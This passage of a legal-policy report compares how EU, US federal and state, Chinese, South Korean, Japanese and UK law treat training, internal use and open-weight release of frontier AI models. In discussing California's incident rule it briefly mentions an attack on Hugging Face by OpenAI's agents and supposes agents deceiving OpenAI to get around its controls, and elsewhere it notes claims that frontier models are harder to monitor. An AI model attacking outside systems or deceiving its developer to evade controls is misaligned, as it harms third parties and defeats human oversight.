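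Most of those cards (1,129) claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two. Some owners passed the responsibility to users. Only nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that its model was not a general-purpose model because the Act's threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The Act contains no such threshold; the figure is an indicative one in the Commission's guidelines. Another card described its release as "preliminarily assessed" to be outside the provider duties.

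Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption. They warn that many may be wrong to do so, since earlier research found that fewer than half of the models had a model card. They write that the exemption requires information about a model's training, but the Act requires information about its use, which they state correctly in a footnote.

The 0.033 per cent figure does not measure how many developers break the law. Most files on Hugging Face are datasets, demonstrations, small models or light modifications of other people's models, and their owners have no obligations under Article 53. A provider may also publish its training summary elsewhere, or comply without naming the Act. The card that cited 10^23 FLOP is only one case, but it is more revealing because its owner treated guidance as statute.

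In a discussion that the study quotes, the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that it had retired them, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

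The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer, dates them to the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, five days earlier than Mondaq does. His firm represents providers, so he was in a good position to know. The AI Office titled each one a "simple request for information" and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

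Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal discussions. An open-weight developer could easily be in the second group, because the exemption does not remove the duty to publish a summary. Although these requests are called "simple", Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply or gives misleading answers.

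In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter also calls for the EU to be able to check what providers report, including how much compute they used. Whether a model is treated as above 10^25 FLOP currently depends largely on the developer's own estimate.

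As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market. An industry executive quoted by Help Net Security expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. Staffing may also limit what the AI Office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, an advocacy group that also signed the open letter. The report found the office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

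The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the model duties in Articles 53 to 55. Insiders can report breaches anonymously through a separate tool, and a company that builds a system on someone else's model can complain to the Office about that model's provider. Since anyone can build on published weights, an open-weight developer may face complaints from companies it has never dealt with.

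All of this depends on the company being a provider. Article 91, which covers requests for information, applies to providers of general-purpose models, so a company that has trained a frontier model but marketed nothing can reply that it is not a provider. The Commission could point to an internal use it considers essential to a product, or to a planned release. If the company had neither, the Commission would have little in the Act to justify its request.

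## What do American state laws and federal proposals leave unsaid?

The EU AI Act hardly applies to a company that trains a frontier model but never markets it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated such a company even before training began. The governor vetoed it, and the state laws enacted since then mostly require developers to describe their precautions. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, but it is considering federal rules along with clauses that would stop states from enforcing their own. Those clauses could protect developers from state regulation even on matters the federal rules don't address.

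### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, placed its first duties on developers before training began. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California legislature passes bills regulating AI* (2024), these included securing the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, being able to shut it down fully and promptly, and adopting a written safety protocol. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. As thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains, a fine-tuned version counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

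The shutdown duty did not ban open-weight release, because it covered training and the copies a developer controlled, but not copies on other people's machines. Another clause posed a greater threat to open-weight developers. According to the digest on Plural Policy, the bill prohibited a developer from making a model available for public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to consider what others might do with them after removing the safeguards.

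In July 2024, Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that this prohibition did not mention private or non-profit use, which left companies with in-house models unsure whether it applied to them. The legislature's final text resolved this by covering any use except training, evaluation and compliance with the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

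### What SB 53 kept and dropped

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the written safety framework but dropped the shutdown capability, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing a dangerous model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds no shutdown requirement in the newer bills it examines from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

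According to CSIS, California's legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Because legislators removed the duty, a court would be unlikely to interpret the Act as requiring audits.

Under the Act's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use enough computation to pass the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when its training run begins, whether or not it plans to market the model. This point is uncertain under the EU Act.

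The definition of a frontier model is less helpful, because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company starts a 100-day run on 1 March, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It is a frontier developer from the first day, but its model does not pass the threshold until 20 April. If a duty concerns "frontier models", the company can argue that it had no such model before then.

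SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both API access and open-weight release. Before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model in either way, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The Act neither exempts open-weight release nor adds conditions to it.

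Under California's Act, internal use is not deployment because no third party receives the model, but the definition of catastrophic risk still includes risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks they have assessed. The Act does not otherwise restrict how they use the model internally.

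A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must report serious incidents and publish a shorter report on deployment, but they do not need a safety framework. Under this test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing is a small developer, regardless of the models it trains.

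California's incident rule is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under that definition, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The European Commission's guidelines count stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, but California's legislature wrote the injury condition into the definition, so an official could not drop it by interpretation.

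California has no equivalent of the Commission's one-third rule for people who modify models. Someone who lightly fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the Act's definition depends on how much computing power that person has used or intends to use. This reading is arguable, since another clause counts the original training run together with later changes.

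### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers approved SB 315 in 2026.

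The table follows CSIS's comparison.

| Act | Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, internal use or release | Get the state's approval first | No | No | No |
| Training, internal use or release | Adopt and publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Be able to shut the model down fully | No | No | No |
| Training and internal use | Protect weights and systems from intruders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
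| Release | Assess the model's severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Use an outside evaluator or auditor | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Any | Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |

The largest difference among the three states' laws is the Illinois audit, which lets an auditor check whether the company did what it promised. In California and New York, a developer mainly has to follow a framework it wrote itself, and outsiders learn what it chooses to publish. None of the three states lets an official stop a training run or refuse a release merely because the model is dangerous.

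New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California's deadline depends on severity. A company with customers in both states will probably follow the stricter rule, which gives New York some influence over how developers behave in California.

### Why open-weight models mostly escape

SB 53's definition of deployment clearly covers open-weight release, but few open-weight models have exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters would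 need about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training alone.

These are older models, and reinforcement learning can add a lot of computation that the calculation leaves out, so some newer open models may be closer to the threshold than their size suggests. But capability does not depend only on a model's own training compute. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes Chinese open models that rival the best American ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of improperly distilling American models. If he is right, part of Kimi K3's ability comes from computation by other companies, which SB 53's definition does not clearly count.

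Chae and colleagues call what the thresholds leave out a safety gap. One of their concerns is that people who download a model often cannot tell which other models shaped its behaviour. In legal theory, this gap is mostly axiological, meaning that the law covers the case but critics think the result is wrong. Under SB 53, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP has no duties.

### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

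The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which companies may submit their most advanced models to federal agencies for review before release. CSIS traces the order to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic restricted its release in April. The White House then briefly considered allowing developers to release such models only "after they've been proven safe", as the economic adviser Kevin Hassett put it, but made the reviews voluntary in the final order.

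A company that declines a review under the order breaks no law, so developers keep the same weak permission to release a model that they had before. The order does give them a practical reason to cooperate, since officials may be less friendly to a company that refused a review when it needs something else from them. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release.

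A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, says officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the scheme would not test open-weight models from their Chinese competitors. The report also describes the decision more broadly, as leaving out open-weight models in general. The government had not published the framework and might keep it private, so outsiders could not check whether the decision also covered American open-weight models.

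This decision is at most weak permission to publish weights, because developers had no duty from which it could excuse them. A developer left out of a voluntary test loses a chance to show that its model is safe and gains no defence against a lawsuit or a later prohibition. According to the same report, some officials had considered restricting open-weight models. An oral statement at a private meeting would be a poor basis for expecting officials to keep tolerating these models, because they could reverse it at another meeting.

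### How pre-emption changes silence

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can displace state law expressly, or a court can infer that a federal statute does so, but either way there must be a statute. After federal controls on petroleum prices ended, Puerto Rico limited the profits that companies could make on gasoline. The companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988) because Congress had left no law in force that required a free market.

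By the same reasoning, Congress's inaction on AI training and open release does not by itself stop California or Illinois from regulating them. The administration has nevertheless tried to discourage state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law impliedly pre-empts conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Colorado had replaced its Act with a notice-based law in May, before any court ruled on the suits against the original Act.

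State law can also be silent because of political pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that in February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier models, and the bill died in the Senate. Its failure gave Utah developers no legal protection, since the legislature could pass the bill next year.

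An express federal ban on state AI rules would protect developers even if Congress imposed no duties of its own. Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety report before releasing any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a company wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would owe the state a report. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety duties in exchange. Under that moratorium, the state could not have required the report for ten years, and the company would not have owed one to the federal government either. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

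### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the clause on state law had earlier drawn Trahan significant criticism. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft would displace for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would keep their general laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment.

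The company in the example could not tell from this summary whether it still owed its state a report. The state could argue that its rule regulates deployment, because publishing weights makes a model available. The company could answer that the report concerns tests done during development. The sponsors' view probably favours the company. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Like the company's report, those summaries are due when a developer makes its system available but concern how the system was developed.

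AB 2013 shows how the draft could create a gap that states could not fill. AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, while the draft's federal duties would fall only on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If Congress preempted AB 2013, smaller developers would no longer have to comply with it and would have no federal duties under the draft.

Summaries of the draft differ on whether it would override the newer state safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* stated that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which suggests that federal duties would replace them. As a sponsor's office, it is the better guide to the sponsors' intent, but a court would start with the text.

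Opponents objected to the exchange itself. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts the draft with the much broader moratorium that had failed a year earlier. The contrast favours the draft, since its three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the matter.

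### What the FRONTIER Act would say about training and release

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925. It would regulate more of the process than any current state law, beginning before training. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement of its identity, owners and contacts with the Commerce Department. The bill makes this a registration duty and gives officials no power to refuse a complete filing because the model looks dangerous.

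The bill also treats open-weight release as a separate event. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that offers a model through an API in March and publishes the weights in June would have to publish a transparency report for the March release and another by the time it releases the weights. SB 53's definition of deployment does not distinguish between the two kinds of release.

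Large developers would send the department a summary of assessed risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The largest ones would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards, including those for models they never release. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

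A developer is "large" under the bill if, over the previous 36 months, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include many well-funded companies that SB 53 treats as small. But the bill requires both conditions, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and has no revenue would not be large. If it also did not release its model, it would not have to publish a framework or a transparency report, and would owe the government little beyond incident reports.

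The compute threshold remains 10^26 FLOP. Officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it, although the bill requires them to set it so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk. If a distilled model proved dangerous at 10^24 FLOP, only Congress could bring it within the Act. Because the bill gives officials discretion only to raise the threshold, it is hard to argue that they have implied authority to lower it.

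The strongest power, in Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would ordinarily last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. An order against an open-weight release would therefore need to come before publication.

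Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model in any other way on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that legislation should end the use of older powers that were designed for other purposes and give the affected company no due process. Section 8 would end their use only when the stated ground is imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited foreign access to a model, for example, could still use export control, as the government did against Anthropic in June.

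### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. "New" could mean enacted after the federal Act, which would leave SB 53 in force, or going beyond the federal obligations, which would preempt most of it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) supports the second reading because it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The clause also forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and the ban on enforcement would add less if it covered only future laws.

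The section also protects more developers than the bill regulates. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. The company that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore not have to report under the federal Act, but could claim that section 9(b) shields it from its state's reporting duty.

The state would have a good reply, because the bar on transparency rules applies only to information about catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model, so the bar would not cover the state's report. This reply is weaker for incident reports, because that part of section 9 refers to safety or security incidents involving "an AI model". A court might let the state require the company's test results but not a report when a thief copies the weights.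 It is doubtful that the drafters intended this odd result.

Section 9(b) does not expressly bar states from imposing some heavier rules. The three areas it closes to states do not include a duty to keep a shutdown capability or an outright ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights. On the wording alone, California could revive those parts of SB 1047 but could not require a developer to publish its safety tests. It also could not require a licence, because the auditing area includes approvals as a condition of training or release. A developer could argue that a state ban obstructs the federal scheme, but that argument would be harder to win because Congress would have listed the areas it meant to close.

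States would also keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people who use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchasing. Even where section 9(b) protected a developer from a state AI statute, it would not give the developer a general defence to a negligence claim.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary that replaces this clause with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text is not yet public and that state laws more protective than the federal Act would survive. The Act would override weaker state rules.

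If the federal Act set only a floor, a state could add duties where the Act had none. The company in the example would have to publish the safety report the state requires, because a report is more protective than no report. It could no longer treat the 10^26 threshold as a decision to leave smaller models unregulated nationwide.

Courts would still have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but, like California, counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours but counts every theft, so the state has the stricter deadline but the weaker definition. A court that compared whole laws would have to choose one, while a court that compared provisions could require a report of every theft and apply the 24-hour deadline to thefts the state law covers. Comparing provisions protects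 the public better, but it gives companies more complicated duties, the kind of complexity they hoped a federal law would end.

### The Senate draft and the new Congress

In September, three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a different kind of bill, which would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have.

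Under such a law, a developer with a duty of care could not defend a reckless open-weight release on the grounds that the statute doesn't mention weights. The law's effect on training would depend on whether the final text covered models before release. A power to block releases would not by itself let officials stop a company from training a model or using it in-house, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop both.

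The November elections changed who will write these bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, a kind of internal use that SB 53 covers only in general terms.

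Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects interest in AI legislation from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president remains in office. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans, and they are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

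Some proposals Crowell & Moring lists go well beyond disclosure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to oversee it. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical way to shut down their systems. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, and Wiener, who wrote that bill, has won a seat in the House.

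LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action as of September. If the present Congress does not pass the bill, it will lapse in early January and need to be reintroduced. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the next Congress begins.

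## How do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom treat the same acts?

The European Union and the American states with frontier AI laws let companies train a model and publish its weights without first getting approval. China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom mostly do the same, but for different reasons. A court interpreting a statute's silence needs to know the reason for it.

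### China's exclusion for research

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI but have not offered such a service to the mainland public. A company can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without any duties under the Measures.

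The drafters clearly meant to exclude research. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* lists the exclusion among the notable changes from the April 2023 consultation draft. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) also finds the final version more tolerant of immature services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final version added three articles favourable to business, including one that commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". However, a statute could override the exclusion, because seven government bodies, not the national legislature, issued the Measures.

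The exclusion ends when a company offers a service to the public, so the Measures regulate training indirectly, as a condition of offering that service. Article 7 requires providers to train on lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. On the wording of Article 2, a company has no duties under the Measures while it trains a model that it has not yet released. But if it trains on unlawful data, it may have to retrain the model before it can lawfully open a public chatbot. Officials can also require a provider to explain where its training data came from.

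### Is publishing weights a service?

The Measures do not mention weights. They define a provider as a person or organisation that uses generative AI to provide services, including through "programmable interfaces and other means". That definition clearly covers an API. A regulator could argue that a public download is one of the "other means", because it gives the public the same model.

The duties in the Measures suggest that a developer that only posts a model's weights is not a provider. Providers must sign agreements with registered users, keep users' inputs confidential, maintain a stable service, and stop the model from generating illegal content when they discover it. A developer that has only posted weights has no registered users, does not see what people enter into the model, and cannot stop a downloaded copy. If one company posts weights and another builds a public chatbot with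 them, the better reading is that the second company is the provider, but Chinese regulators do not appear to have ruled on this.

The question matters most for a laboratory that only publishes weights, because running a chatbot for the public in mainland China already makes a developer a provider.

If no other law sets a penalty for breaching the Measures, Article 21 lets officials warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the breach. They may suspend the service if the breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. The article only provides penalties for breaches of the Measures, so officials could not use it to punish a laboratory that the Measures do not cover.

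### China's export rules of October 2026

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that the government could stop these releases "through legal or other means", and infers that officials have not yet considered the risk unacceptable. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government had not decided how to balance these goals. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts thought regulation might soon change.

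On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
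- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the size test. One of the four is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which only 95 billion are active at a time. If its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the compute would be:

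C = 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about one-sixth of the compute threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would miss the model.

The proposal treats open-weight release leniently. Weights that are already public would need no licence. This exemption cannot cover their first publication, but the commerce ministry promises an automatic licence for that, which would let exports proceed almost as soon as the developer files. The ministry also says, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that giving foreigners access through an API would not count as exporting the model's technology. The 2023 Measures, by contrast, cover a public API but probably not a download.

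Training data could also affect whether a company may export a model. The proposal would prohibit the export of models that are trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and offered as services. Models trained on "important data", the next category, would generally need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) points out that these controls could apply to a model even if the data never leaves China.

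The licensing rules were not yet in force on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them as proposed. However, since 16 October exporters have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list. This duty covers authorising people abroad to use technology located in China, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. An open-source licence authorises anyone in the world to use the weights, so the duty probably covers open-weight release too.

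Two companies have apparently acted on that view. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Neither company made any of the four models that ChinaTalk lists as having more than 2 trillion parameters. They may have met the top-ten test, had a larger model ready, or registered out of caution. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as in effect. For now, a Chinese developer that publishes a listed model must register and has only a promise of lenient treatment later.

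### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), its strictest rules for frontier models apply to systems trained with a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Under Article 32, summarised in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, operators must identify, assess and mitigate the risks of these systems throughout their lifecycle. Baker Botts reports that a draft notice adds risk-based criteria to the compute threshold, so the operator of a model above the threshold might still have no safety duties. The rules are expected to cover very few advanced models, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

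Summaries of South Korea's AI Basic Act do not make clear whether Article 32 covers a model that a company trains but never offers to anyone. Chambers describes the duty as applying to operators "using" large systems, which could include a company that uses its own model internally. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Act gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain each duty applies to.

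South Korea's AI Basic Act defines two kinds of operator: one that develops and provides AI, and one that uses that AI to provide products or services. A company that keeps its model to itself is neither, so Article 32 probably does not apply to it. The word "lifecycle" can still matter under this reading, because a company that offers a model would also have to deal with risks from its development. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US International Trade Administration guide for exporters, advises companies to assess compliance before launch.

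The Act has no separate rule for open-weight release. A company can provide a model without charging for it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold probably becomes an operator. The Act may apply even if the developer publishes from abroad, since Baker Botts notes that the draft decree covers foreign conduct that affects the Korean market.

The Korean threshold could cover companies that make only small changes to open models. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a Korean company fine-tunes it with another 10^22 FLOP and sells the result. The finished system's total compute exceeds the threshold, although the company contributed less than one ten-thousandth of it. A literal reading of Article 32 would give the company the full safety duties if the system also met the risk criteria. Under the European Commission's one-third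 rule, the company would normally have to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP before it became a provider. There is some logic in giving the company these duties, because it controls the modified version and the original developer does not, but few small companies could assess the risks of a frontier model.

South Korea's government said the framework contained only the minimum necessary requirements. This is good evidence that it meant to leave most models below the threshold alone, but weaker evidence about small models distilled from much larger ones.

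### Japan's deliberate restraint

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) explicitly covers AI research and development and encourages it. The Act directs the state to support research, share computing facilities and data, and train specialists. Under Article 6, research institutions should try to develop AI and disseminate their results. The Act has no compute threshold or rule on model weights, and it creates no offences or fines.

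Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes a stronger duty to cooperate on businesses than on researchers. Under Article 7, companies that develop or offer AI products "must cooperate" with government measures, while under Article 6 research institutions are only expected to try. The government must write guidelines under Article 13. Under Article 16, it must also study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and use the findings to guide and advise developers.

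Suppose Japanese officials learn that a company plans to publish the weights of a model that could help people attack computer networks, and advise it to wait. The company has a duty to cooperate, but if it publishes anyway, the Act provides no penalty and no way to stop it. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials to treat anyone adversely for refusing to follow administrative guidance. The government could still warn the public about the model, and the company might comply to protect its reputation or its relations with officials.

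Article 3 of Japan's Act lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the possible results of AI misuse. The Cabinet Office said a new law was needed alongside existing ones to promote innovation while mitigating risks, because Japan was lagging in AI and many citizens were worried about it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, so its choice of a law without penalties a year later looks deliberate. A court would find almost no basis in the Act for an enforceable duty to withhold weights.

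Developers can rely on the current Act when deciding what to publish now, but Japan may not keep relying on cooperation. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary.

### The United Kingdom without a statute

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. The government had planned an AI bill, but Politico reported that it was very unlikely to go ahead (cited in Influence's *December AI policy update*, 2025). In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When the House of Lords discussed AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth and to the AI Security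 Institute, the government body that tests frontier models (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, the MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

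None of this gives a developer much legal protection. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1992), British courts may use a minister's clear statement in Parliament to interpret an ambiguous statute, but there is no statute here to interpret. Narayan's answer is also not a promise a developer could enforce. English courts protect expectations that rest on a clear and unqualified assurance, and a preference about the "vast majority" of systems leaves room for rules on the few most capable models.

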